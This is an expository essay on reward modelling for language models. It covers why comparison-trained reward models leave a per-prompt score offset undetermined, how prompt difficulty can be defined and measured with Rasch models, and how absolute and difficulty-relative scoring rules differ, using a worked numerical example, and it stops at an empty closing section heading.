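# Prompt difficulty and response quality: what it means for rewards to be comparable across prompts

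## Prompts, responses and scores

A large language model takes a piece of text, the prompt x, and produces more text, the response y. The same prompt can produce different responses on different runs, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt, called a policy in reinforcement learning. Developers first train the model to predict text. They then usually have it respond to a large set of prompts, give each response a number called the reward, or score, and use an algorithm to make high-scoring responses more probable. The score may come from a person's rating, a program that checks the response, or a second model that predicts human judgement.

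The prompts in such a set vary widely in difficulty. One may ask the model to convert a temperature and another to find the error in a long proof, and a routine answer to the first can be better in absolute terms than almost anything the model produces for the second. Both answers get scores on what looks like a single scale. Those scores could track how good each answer is whatever the prompt, or they could track quality relative to the prompt's difficulty, so that an excellent answer to a hard question scores like an excellent answer to an easy one. No scale can do both in general, and many training procedures end up with one or the other, or a mix of the two, without anybody having chosen it.

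### Two prompts and six responses

For example, suppose prompt E is an easy task, converting a temperature from one unit to another, and prompt H is a hard one, finding the error in a long proof. Each prompt has three possible responses.

| Prompt | Values of the three responses | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| E (convert a temperature) | 7, 8, 9 | 8 |
| H (find the error in a long proof) | 1, 3, 8 | 4 |

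The means are calculated by assuming that a reference policy, a fixed model used as the standard of comparison, gives each response to a prompt with probability 1/3. The values are stipulated and don't come from a rater or reward model. They fix how good each response is, so that one can compare how different scoring methods would score the same responses.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

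People cannot read and rate every response that a policy produces during training, so developers train a reward model, a function r(x, y) that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence. Developers fine-tune a model on good examples of the task, then sample pairs of responses to the same prompt from it. Human labellers mark which response in each pair they prefer. Developers fit the reward model to those choices and use it to score responses in the reinforcement learning that follows. The reward model is usually a language model itself. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* explains that the common design adds a small linear layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the text into a single score.

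Labellers supply choices, though, and the reward model has to supply numbers. The standard bridge between the two is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams from the results of their matches:

P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, two points 88 percent, and five points more than 99 percent. If a reward model gave the responses in the example their stipulated values, it would predict that a labeller prefers the best answer to the second best 73 times in 100 on E and 99 times in 100 on H.

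To fit the model, developers minimise the Bradley–Terry loss. For a pair in which the labeller chose y_c and rejected y_r, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

and training lowers its average over all the pairs. With the natural logarithm, the loss is 0.31 when the chosen response leads by a point and 1.31 when it trails by a point, so training pushes chosen responses above rejected ones.

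The formula rests on assumptions that practitioners rarely write down. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set that suffices. They assume that each response to a prompt has a fixed true value, and that each annotator misjudges both responses by some amount and picks the one that then looks better. They also assume that the difference between the two misjudgements follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped distribution whose cumulative distribution function is σ. In reward modelling, they point out, a given response typically appears in only one comparison. By contrast, a public leaderboard that ranked 130 language models by the same formula used more than 1.7 million comparisons, and each model took part in over 26,000 of them on average. One comparison is not enough to estimate a response's score, so the network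 has to predict the score from the text, using what it learned from other prompts and responses.

### The constant that the comparisons leave free

Both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt. Suppose someone takes a trained reward model and adds an amount c(x) to every score for prompt x, choosing the amount separately for each prompt. Then

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

r′(x, y1) − r′(x, y2) = r(x, y1) + c(x) − r(x, y2) − c(x) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)

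The loss depends only on this difference, which hasn't changed, so the loss is the same too. The amount c(x) is the prompt offset. In the example, an offset of 4 on H turns scores of 1, 3 and 8 into 5, 7 and 12. The best answer to the proof question now scores well above the best temperature conversion, but every predicted preference is unchanged.

Textbook accounts often state a weaker version of this. Lambert, for example, notes that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Here the constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) helpfully pictures each prompt as having its own Bradley–Terry model and scoring function, with one shared network standing in for all of them. In this picture, each prompt's model has a zero point that can be set independently of the others.

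Even with unlimited comparisons between responses to H, we could learn the gaps between their scores as precisely as we liked, but we still would not know how H's scores should compare with E's. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and describe this as a well-known under-specification in this family of models. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves the same invariance and calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

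A trained network still outputs a number for every response, so it has some offset for every prompt. The loss doesn't determine that offset, and what offsets reward models actually have is an empirical question. Developers can also set the offset by convention. Rafailov and colleagues report that earlier projects normalised rewards to average zero on each prompt to reduce variance. This also determines how scores compare across prompts, because an average response to any prompt gets zero, however good or bad that average is.

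One could instead collect comparisons that tie the prompts together. Sun and colleagues argue that the theory doesn't restrict comparisons to a single prompt, and they study annotation in which the two responses answer different prompts. The offsets then no longer cancel, because the difference in scores contains c(x1) − c(x2), and the loss penalises a wrong value of it. But annotators now have to judge whether the 9 on E is better than the 8 on H. If they all allow for difficulty, the scores will be adjusted for it too. If only some do, the offsets will be an unintended compromise between the two ways of judging.

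### Training on ratings instead

In the main alternative, people rate one response at a time. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset from Nvidia, annotators rate the helpfulness of each response on a five-point scale from 0 to 4. Developers then train the reward model by regression, minimising the squared difference between its score and the rating.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, split this loss in a way that shows exactly where it differs from the Bradley–Terry loss. Take n responses to one prompt, let e_j be the score of response j minus its rating, and let ē be the average of these errors. Then

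(1/n) Σ e_j² = (1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + ē²

The first term on the right measures errors in the gaps between responses to the prompt. The second is the squared difference between the mean score and the mean rating. A prompt offset changes only the second term. Suppose raters give the responses on H their stipulated values of 1, 3 and 8, and a reward model scores them 5, 7 and 12. Every gap is right, so the first term is zero. The mean score is 8 and the mean rating is 4, so the second term is 16. The Bradley–Terry loss would be the same for a model that scored the responses 1, 3 and 8.

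Regression therefore fixes the offset, but at whatever level the raters used. If they gave the best available answer to a hard question a 4 out of sympathy, the model learns to score with the same leniency.

A developer who has ratings can also train pairwise, by subtracting the ratings within each prompt and training on the differences. For three responses to a prompt, the average squared error in those differences is exactly three times the first term above, so this method is regression without the mean term. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study when dropping that term helps. They assume the true reward is a part that the model can learn plus an arbitrary term b(x) that depends only on the prompt. Regression on the raw ratings has to fit b(x) as well, and when the model cannot represent it, the misfit can distort the estimated gaps between responses. Differencing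 removes b(x) before training. For reward models that are linear in a fixed set of features, neither method is always better. Differencing removes the bias that b(x) causes but can make the estimates noisier, so regression on the raw ratings may do better when the misfit is small. Lee and colleagues judge both methods by how well they recover the gaps within a prompt, which are enough to pick the best response. Differencing does not help a developer who also needs the levels.

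The best-matched experiment has the same limit. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected preferences for the same prompts and responses that already had HelpSteer2 ratings, then trained regression and Bradley–Terry reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter base. The best regression model scored 93.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch scored 92.7. The scores are close, but RewardBench checks whether a model gives the better of two responses to the same prompt a higher score, so a prompt offset cannot affect the result.

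The raw scores were less alike. The regression model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful and 3 mostly helpful. Scores from the strongest Bradley–Terry model, which started from the regression model's weights, ranged from −33.5 to about 2.7 on the benchmark's responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that one has to interpret such scores relative to those of other responses to the same prompt, and they recommend regression models for filtering data by a fixed threshold. Comparisons can distinguish between responses with equal ratings, which partly explains their popularity. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases.

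The word "pointwise" can be confusing because it can describe either what a reward model takes as input or how it was trained. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) applies it to any reward model that scores one response at a time, however it was trained. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chat models in production, uses it in that sense for a reward model that is trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and guides the reinforcement learning. Such a model scores one response at a time but still has a free offset on every prompt. Below, "pointwise" refers to ratings and to training on their levels, and "pairwise" refers to comparisons and to training on differences.

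### What the policy is trained to raise

Once the reward model exists, policy training repeats a short cycle. The algorithm draws a prompt from the training set, samples one or more responses from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the policy so that responses with higher scores become more likely. The quantity it tries to raise is the expected reward,

V(π) = E_{x∼ρ} E_{y∼π(·|x)} [r(x, y)]

where π is the policy and ρ is the distribution from which the prompts come. In words: average the score over the responses the policy gives to a prompt, then average over prompts. In practice developers usually subtract a penalty, β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The penalty keeps the policy among responses of the kind on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

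If E and H are equally common and scores equal the stipulated values, the reference policy has an expected reward of (8 + 4)/2 = 6. A policy that always gave the best available answer would reach (9 + 8)/2 = 8.5. Adding the offset of 4 back to H's scores raises the reference policy's expected reward from 6 to 8 without improving any of its answers.

The problem arises in the outer average, which adds scores from different prompts. Training a reward model only on same-prompt comparisons does not require its scores to be comparable across prompts.

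### The question

Whether the 9 on E and the 8 on H should receive the same score depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it is meant to track quality, the 9 should score higher, because it is by stipulation the better response. If it is meant to show how well the model did with the prompt it faced, the two might score the same, because each is the best response available on its prompt. The 8 might even score higher, because it is four points above the reference policy's average on H, while the 9 is only one point above the average on E.

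How much the answer matters depends on how the scores are used. Someone choosing among the three responses to H can ignore it, since no offset changes their order, but it matters when filtering a dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski study a developer who pools responses to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring fraction. An offset then moves all the responses to a prompt up or down together relative to the rest of the pool. In the example, a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring of the six responses keeps the 9 on E. An offset of 2 on H turns its 8 into a 10, so the developer keeps the answer about the proof instead.

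Policy training is harder to classify. It chooses among responses to one prompt at a time, as in the first case, but its objective is the average reward across all prompts, as in the second.

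## What makes a prompt difficult, and what makes a response good

In the running example, H seems much harder than E because the reference policy's answers are worth 4 on average for H and 8 for E. But the best available answer is worth 8 for H and 9 for E, so by that measure the two prompts are almost equally difficult. Anyone who wants to adjust scores for difficulty has to choose which measure to use. Some possible measures aren't in the table of values, such as the hours a rater may need to check a claim about a long proof.

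### Five kinds of difficulty

People call a prompt difficult when the policy in training usually fails on it, when a fixed group of people or models usually fails on it, when even the best answer is poor, when an answer takes effort or special knowledge to check, or when a mistake would be costly. Each prompt below is difficult in only one of these ways, so a prompt that is difficult in one way need not be difficult in another.

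| What is difficult | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Success for the current policy | Count the letters in a long word (for a policy that reads text in chunks of several letters) |
| Success for a fixed population | State a company's unpublished style rules (for a policy that has just trained on them) |
| Giving a good answer at all | Name the cause of the First World War in one word |
| Checking the answer | Summarise a 400-page report on park maintenance |
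| Avoiding serious harm from a mistake | State the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller |

Developers can set a different standard for success on each prompt. For the question about the war, a response might succeed if it gives any word that a historian would accept. If t is the lowest value that counts as success, the chance of success is the probability that the policy's response has a value of at least t. The reference policy succeeds on H two times in three if t is 3, one time in three if t is 8, and never if t is 9.

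A policy's chance of success also changes as it learns. Suppose training raises its probability of scoring 8 on H from 1/3 to 0.9. With t at 8, H is now easy for this policy, but the proof is as long as before and the best answer is still worth 8. Training methods that weight prompts by success rate therefore use a measure of difficulty that changes during training.

A low success rate doesn't always mean the task is intellectually demanding. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that test designers can make a question harder by bundling easy tasks together. If a model gets each of ten additions right 95 percent of the time, independently, it gets all ten right only about 60 percent of the time. Giving a multiple-choice question fewer options raises the success rate by making a lucky guess more likely,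 but doesn't change the reasoning required.

The best attainable answer can mean the best of all possible responses, or the best response that the current policy has a realistic chance of producing. In the example these are the same, because each prompt has only three responses. For a real policy, the second can be much worse than the first.

Checking a response can be easier or harder than producing it. Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* gives sudoku as an example of a task that takes much longer to solve than to check. The park report is the opposite case, since a language model can write a plausible summary in seconds, but a rater has to read 400 pages to check it. How hard a response is to check also depends on the checker. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of language models that grade short answers, found no reliable link between how well human raters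 agreed on an item and how well the models' grades matched human ones.

A prompt's stakes are how bad a mistake would be, which may be unrelated to how likely a mistake is. The painkiller question is a routine lookup, but a wrong answer could kill someone.

### Separating ability from difficulty

A raw success rate mixes the difficulty of the prompts with the ability of whoever answered them. Test designers often separate the two with a model that Georg Rasch published in 1960, the simplest in a family called item response theory. It gives each test taker an ability θ and each question, or item, a difficulty b:

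P(success) = σ(θ − b)

The function σ is the same as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the Rasch model in effect treats each attempt as a match between a test taker and an item. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50 percent. The table shows the chances of success for three language models on two sets of items.

| | Easy items (b = −1) | Hard items (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model (θ = 3) | 98% | 73% |
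| Middling model (θ = 1) | 88% | 27% |
| Weak model (θ = 0) | 73% | 12% |

Suppose the strong model has taken only the hard items and the weak model only the easy ones. Both succeed 73 percent of the time, so the results don't show that one is more able. Adding 3 to both the weak model's ability and the easy items' difficulty would make the two models equally able and the two sets equally hard without changing any predicted success rate. Pairwise comparisons likewise leave the prompt offset c(x) undetermined.

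Winsteps' *Subsets and connection ambiguities in the data*, a help page for Rasch analysis software, illustrates the same problem with an example in which Russian students take Russian items and American students take American items. If the Russian students score higher, they may be more able or their items may be easier, and it is impossible to tell which from the data.

Having one model take both sets of items solves the problem. If the weak model also takes the hard items, it succeeds 12 percent of the time against the strong model's 73, which shows the difference in ability. If the middling model takes both sets instead, its success rates of 88 and 27 percent correspond to values of θ − b of 2 and −1, so the sets are 3 points apart in difficulty. Since the strong and weak models did equally well on their own sets, they must be 3 points apart in ability.

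Peng, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model*, state the general condition. If we draw a line between each test taker and each item they attempted, a path along these lines must connect any two test takers or items. When there are many test takers and items, a small random share of the possible attempts is enough. Even then, abilities and difficulties are determined only up to a shared constant, because adding the same amount to all of them changes no prediction.

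The connecting results also have to include some surprises. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* (Linacre, 2013) describes Olympic skating data in which nine judges gave five performances only the marks 5.8 and 5.9, while none of the other 75 performances got more than 5.8. The five were better, but the Rasch model cannot estimate by how much. Similarly, if the middling model passed every easy item and failed every hard one, we would know which set was harder, but not by how much.

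Without these links in their data, analysts have to assume something, for instance that two groups of test takers have the same average ability. Linacre warns that such constraints are always somewhat arbitrary. Setting the average reward on each prompt to zero is a constraint of the same kind.

### Difficult for whom

If the Rasch model held exactly, the gap in difficulty between two items would be the same for every test taker. In practice the gap depends a good deal on who is tested, so estimates of difficulty describe a population of test takers as well as the items.

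Recent work on language models treats the models as the test takers. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) fitted the Rasch model to 25 benchmarks, or fixed sets of test questions. On most of them, they ran 12 models of widely different ability, with up to 32 attempts per question. They reject the raw failure rate as a measure of difficulty because it ignores the ability of the models that failed. This objection is strongest when different models attempted different questions. If every model attempts every question equally often, the basic Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as their failure rates and changes only the spacing between them.

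Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets from a public leaderboard. When they tested newer models not used in the estimates, accuracy fell steadily as estimated difficulty rose. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed whole benchmarks on one difficulty scale using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks so that the remaining models would link the benchmarks, and by convention set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande. They suspect that the scale overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet done well.

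Difficulty for models is only loosely related to difficulty for people. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* compares the two using rank correlations, which are 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The number of reasoning steps in a problem had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found more agreement between models' error rates and human difficulty labels, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.54 on two problem sets. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) compared difficulty across 18 whole Vietnamese exams and found almost no agreement between people and most of the models it tested. Human candidates did worst on the 2025 mathematics exam, averaging 4.78 out of 10, but one model got full marks on it. With only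 18 exams, a modest correlation could go unnoticed. Still, a rater who allows for difficulty by imagining how hard a person would find the prompt may misjudge how hard it is for a model.

Difficulty is also hard to judge from a prompt's text. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage, 2026) studied a dataset that asks how the meanings of two sentences are related. Features such as sentence length and word rarity explained less than 5 percent of the variation in how much annotators disagreed, and less than 10 percent of the variation in how hard the examples were for three small models to learn. Examples that annotators disagreed on more did tend to be harder for the models. *Atom Learning Model (ALM)* (2026) reports on classroom software in which a language model wrote questions and labelled each as basic, moderate or advanced. Over 730 questions, the labels had a correlation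 of −0.01 with pupils' success rates. Some questions had only five scored attempts, which makes the rates noisy. If stronger pupils tended to get the advanced questions, raw success rates would also hide a real difference in difficulty.

Even within one population, a single number per item doesn't fully describe difficulty. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) gives each item a discrimination a as well as a difficulty b, so that a model of ability θ succeeds with probability σ(a(θ − b)). Suppose one item has a = 2 and b = 1, and another has a = 0.5 and b = 0. A model of ability −1 succeeds on them 2 and 38 percent of the time, and a model of ability 3 succeeds 98 and 82 percent of the time, so the first item is harder for the weaker model and the second is harder for the stronger one. As *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes, this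 version still predicts that a more able model does better on every item. Ho and colleagues found exceptions in Anthropic's Claude models, which did better than their overall ability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images.

Zhou and colleagues try to avoid depending on a population. They wrote rubrics for 18 separate demands, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of particular fields, and had a language model rate each question from 0 to 5 or above on every one. They predict, for example, that a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four of these scales will fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question requires 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2. Separate ratings explain failures better than a single difficulty number can. However, a developer who wants to adjust one score for difficulty would still have to combine the 18 ratings,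 and any choice of weights would favour some kinds of system over others.

### Three kinds of quality

The word "good" is ambiguous too. A response can be good because it is valuable to the user, because it comes close to the best possible answer, or because it shows skill. The numbers stipulated in the example are best read as value to the user. By that measure, the 9 on E is better than the 8 on H, though both responses are equally close to the best possible answer to their prompts.

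Skill shown is what a response reveals about the ability of the model or person that produced it, and we can measure it using the Rasch table. The strong model is about six times as likely as the weak one to succeed on a hard item (73 percent against 12), but only 1.3 times as likely to succeed on an easy one, so success on the hard item is much better evidence of high ability. Failure on the easy item is stronger evidence of low ability, since the weak model is about 15 times as likely as the strong one to fail it.

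A response often rates high on one of these three kinds of quality and low on another. A correct painkiller dose is valuable to the user but takes almost no skill to give. The best one-word account of the First World War is the best possible answer to a prompt that asks for one, but it is of little use to anyone. An ingenious failed attempt at an open problem may show great skill without being useful to the user.

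Skill also depends on facts outside the response. Zhou and colleagues note that a model may succeed because it memorised the question or guessed well. A memorised answer is as useful to the user as one the model worked out, and a reward model that sees only the prompt and the response cannot distinguish the two.

### Four awkward prompts

If a prompt asks what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday, the best response is that this cannot be known. That response fully meets the standard of closeness, though it doesn't give the user what they asked for. It is easy to write, but policies often fail to write it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length can detect internally that a problem is unsolvable and still not state this in their responses, so a low success rate for these models doesn't show a lack of understanding.

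*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models abstain when a question can't be answered. It counts a reply as a proper abstention if, for example, it admits ignorance or points out what is wrong with the question. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used 8,220 of its prompts, about 45 percent of them unanswerable. Because the rest were answerable, a model could not do well by always declining. But the benchmark only classifies replies as abstaining or not abstaining, so a bare "I don't know" scores the same as an explanation of why nobody could know, even though a user would value the explanation more.

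"I don't know" can also be a poor reply. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes asking what kind of question this is from asking why a particular model cannot answer it. If a question has a known answer that the policy lacks, "I don't know" may be the best response the policy can honestly give, but it is far from the best possible response.

When a request is ambiguous, even the best possible answer is hard to define. Suppose a user asks when the match starts, and two matches are equally likely to be the one they mean. Giving one time is worth 8 if the guess is right and 1 if it is wrong, for an average of 4.5, while giving both times is worth 7 either way. Giving both is therefore the best response based on the prompt alone. A rater who has one match in mind will compare that response with the 8 for giving only that match's time, and will mark the policy down for not knowing something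 the prompt didn't contain.

When a user asks for help poisoning someone, the value of a response has to include other people's interests, because value to the user alone would favour a working recipe over a refusal. Refusing is then the best response, and the prompt is easy in most senses even though the stakes are high. The prompt also doesn't fit a scale with a single ability, since a model that knows more chemistry could write a better recipe but isn't any better at refusing.

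If a prompt asks only for the word "yes", every competent response is as good as it can be, but it shows almost no skill and has little value. The Rasch estimate of an item's difficulty is minus infinity if every model tested succeeds and plus infinity if every model fails, though by convention software reports a finite number instead. When every model fails, the results don't show whether the question is very hard, impossible, or scored with a wrong answer key.

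## Absolute scores and difficulty-relative scores

An absolute score measures how good a response is, regardless of how difficult its prompt is. A difficulty-relative score compares the response with what someone could achieve, or would expect, on that prompt. There are at least four ways to adjust for difficulty, though people often talk as if there were only one. In the running example, the choice of method changes which of two answers scores higher.

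### Five scoring rules

The absolute score of response y to prompt x is the response's value, v(x, y), which in the example is the stipulated number.

Regret is how far a response falls short of the best attainable one. Its negative works as a score, since higher is then better:

v(x, y) − max_{y′} v(x, y′)

Mean subtraction compares the response with m(x), the average value of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt:

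v(x, y) − m(x)

Developers usually estimate m(x) from a few sampled responses, and some methods leave out the response being scored. For the best answer on H, the other two average 2, so its score is 6 instead of 4. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this multiplies every score by J/(J − 1), where J is the number of sampled responses. With three responses, the factor is 1.5 on both prompts, so the comparison between them doesn't change.

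The rank of a response is the probability that it beats a random response from the reference policy. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, count a tie as half a win:

P(v(x, y′) < v(x, y)) + ½ P(v(x, y′) = v(x, y)), with y′ drawn from the reference policy

On either prompt, the worst, middle and best responses then score 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) counts a tie as a full win, which gives scores of 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

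Standardisation subtracts the mean and then divides by s(x), the standard deviation of the reference policy's values on that prompt:

(v(x, y) − m(x)) / s(x)

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, scores each response relative to the group of responses it has just sampled from the policy in training.

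| Response | Absolute value | Value minus best (regret) | Value minus mean | Rank | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, worst | 7 | −2 | −1 | 0.17 | −1.22 |
| E, middle | 8 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| E, best | 9 | 0 | +1 | 0.83 | +1.22 |
| H, worst | 1 | −7 | −3 | 0.17 | −1.02 |
| H, middle | 3 | −5 | −1 | 0.50 | −0.34 |
| H, best | 8 | 0 | +4 | 0.83 | +1.36 |

The best answer on E has a higher absolute score than the best answer on H, the prompt about the proof. The two answers tie on regret and on rank. Subtracting each prompt's mean score puts the H answer three points ahead, and standardising the scores puts it slightly ahead.

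The rules also rank weaker answers differently. The worst temperature conversion is worth 7, and the middle answer about the proof is worth 3. The conversion scores higher by absolute value and by regret, the two tie under mean subtraction, and the answer about the proof scores higher by rank and standardisation. So asking for scores "relative to difficulty" doesn't specify which of these two answers should score higher.

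Suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, and the reference policy succeeds 10 percent of the time on one prompt and 90 percent of the time on another. Regret gives a success 0 on both prompts, because no response could do better. Mean subtraction gives it 0.9 on the harder prompt and 0.1 on the easier one, rank gives 0.95 and 0.55, and standardisation gives 3 and 0.33. These last three rules give a success a higher score when success is rarer, so they come closer to measuring the skill a response shows, whereas regret measures how close the response comes to the best possible answer. None of the four rules adjusts for how hard a response is to check.

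### Shifting and rescaling

Regret and mean subtraction each add a constant to every score on a prompt. Regret adds −9 on E and −8 on H, and mean subtraction adds −8 on E and −4 on H. These constants are prompt offsets, so they don't change the gaps between scores on the same prompt. The best answer still leads the second best by 1 point on E and by 5 on H.

Rank and standardisation change the gaps too. By rank, the best answer leads by one third on both prompts. After standardisation it leads by 1.22 on E and 1.70 on H, because dividing by the standard deviation stretches the narrow range of values on E and compresses the wide range on H. Standardisation keeps the proportions within a prompt, so on H the step from 3 to 8 is still 2.5 times the step from 1 to 3. Rank makes those two steps equal, however far the best answer is ahead of the others.

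Scores have level comparability across prompts if equal scores mean equally good responses, and difference comparability if equal gaps between scores mean equally valuable improvements. The stipulated values have both. Adding a constant to one prompt's scores removes level comparability but preserves difference comparability. Rescaling scores separately for each prompt generally removes both.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a theorem that makes the same distinction. They compare policies by expected score, summed over a finite set of prompts. Two scoring functions put all policies in the same order if and only if one equals the other times a positive number that is the same for every prompt, plus an amount that may vary by prompt. Adding the same amount to all of a prompt's scores therefore never changes which policy is best, but multiplying scores by a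 factor that varies by prompt can.

Prompt offsets don't affect any of the four relative rules. A developer can therefore compute relative scores, but not absolute ones, from a reward model trained only on same-prompt comparisons.

Rank requires even less of the reward model. Balashankar and colleagues prove that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the ranks unchanged, so the ranks are correct whenever the model orders the responses correctly. They call a reward model miscalibrated when its scores on a prompt don't line up with the ranks, and they found this on most of the ten prompts they examined, with 100 responses to each. But this mismatch is an error only if the scores were supposed to be ranks. A model whose scores were exact values could also count as miscalibrated, because values such as 1, 3 and 8 are not evenly spaced as ranks are.

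### Choosing the reference

Mean subtraction, rank and standardisation depend on the reference policy. Suppose developers replace it with a stronger one that gives the best answer on H 80 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent, but does no better on E. The mean on H rises from 4 to 6.8. The best answer on H is still worth 8, but its distance from the mean falls from 4 to 1.2, its rank from 0.83 to 0.60 and its standardised score from 1.36 to 0.49. By rank and standardisation, the best temperature conversion now scores clearly higher than the best answer on H. Regret doesn't change if it is measured from the best possible response.

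If the reference is the policy being trained, as in GRPO, this happens throughout training. Once the policy always gives the best answer on H, that answer scores 0 under mean subtraction. Standardisation would divide zero by zero, so developers usually add a small constant to the denominator, as *PrismaCoder* (2026) does when training models to write code for visual output.

If the reference policy is weak, two responses that both beat everything it produces get the same top rank, even if one is much better. When Matrenok and colleagues trained on responses from a stronger model than the one they were training, one to three reference responses per prompt were enough, because most of the training responses lay in the upper tail of what the reference policy could do. With a single reference response, the rank can only be 0 or 1. When the training responses came from the reference policy itself,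 more reference responses gave better results. Rank estimates are fairly rough even with many samples. Balashankar and colleagues used 100 per prompt, and their error bound guarantees, with 95 percent probability, only that every estimated rank is within 0.14 of the true one.

A developer can also choose a standard between the average and the best. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) recommends a reference score that represents a good response the model can produce, by default the 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores. The transformed score is roughly linear below that point and flattens quickly above it, so improving a poor response counts for far more than improving one that is already good.

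Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how mean subtraction affects a filtered dataset. They had six reward models each score four responses to each of 378 prompts, and kept the top 30 percent. The responses kept by raw score averaged between 3.20 and 3.33 for human-rated helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting the mean score of separately generated reference responses lowered the average by 0.07 to 0.33 points, although the order within each prompt stayed the same. The drop also depended on which model wrote the references, and was 0.03 to 0.09 points larger with six references from a Qwen model than with a mixed set of twelve.

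The experiment judged the selections by human ratings on a common scale, so it assumed that the goal was absolute quality. In this dataset, the reward models' differences between prompts were informative. If they had been noise, subtracting them would have helped even with that goal.

### The case for absolute scores

The premise behind absolute scores is that a score should reflect how much a response benefits the person who asked, so the 9 on E ranks above the 8 on H.

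One can object that the benefit depends on what the user would have had otherwise. Most people can look up a temperature conversion, while few can find the error in a long proof. If the user could have got an answer worth 8 on E without the model and nothing on H, the best answers bring benefits of 1 and 8, so the answer about the proof should score higher. A defender of absolute scores can accept this and say that v should measure the benefit net of the user's alternative, which is also a form of subtraction. But the amount subtracted depends on the user and doesn't change when developers train a better reference policy, so equal scores still mean equal benefits. In practice, such scores are hard to assign because a rater who sees only the prompt and the response has to guess the alternative.

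Benefit itself is also hard to measure. Whitfill and Slocum point out that labellers will almost always prefer a text without an obvious spelling error to the same text with one, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these near-unanimous choices into similar score gaps, though the second improvement matters far more. To measure the size of improvements, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, collecting answers for more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers reported that this took only 6 to 10 percent longer than just choosing the better response.

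The payments seem informative. In one experiment, labellers chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the payments favoured the labellers' preferred model 90 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for training on plain choices. But the payments were hypothetical, and Whitfill and Slocum had to rescale each labeller's amounts to make them comparable across labellers.

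Their argument supports comparing score differences across prompts, but not the absolute scores themselves. A payment measures the gap between two responses to one prompt, and their proposed training loss doesn't determine the constant added to every score for a prompt. Comparable differences are enough if the aim is to prefer models that bring more benefit on a given set of prompts.

A second premise is that an answer's value to the user doesn't depend on how much effort it took to produce. Someone who asked for a temperature conversion gains nothing from learning that the model could have done something harder. So difficulty should affect the score only when it affects the value of the answer.

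The best objection to absolute scores is that training scores are meant to improve future answers, and skill at one task can carry over to others. A policy that learns to find errors in proofs may get better at debugging code, while one that improves at converting temperatures probably won't get better at anything else. That could justify giving hard prompts extra weight. A defender of absolute scores can reply that these later benefits also count, and that developers can measure them by testing the policy on the other tasks. Rarity is a poor substitute for that test, because answers to obscure trivia questions may be rare without teaching a policy anything it can use elsewhere.

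### The case for relative scores

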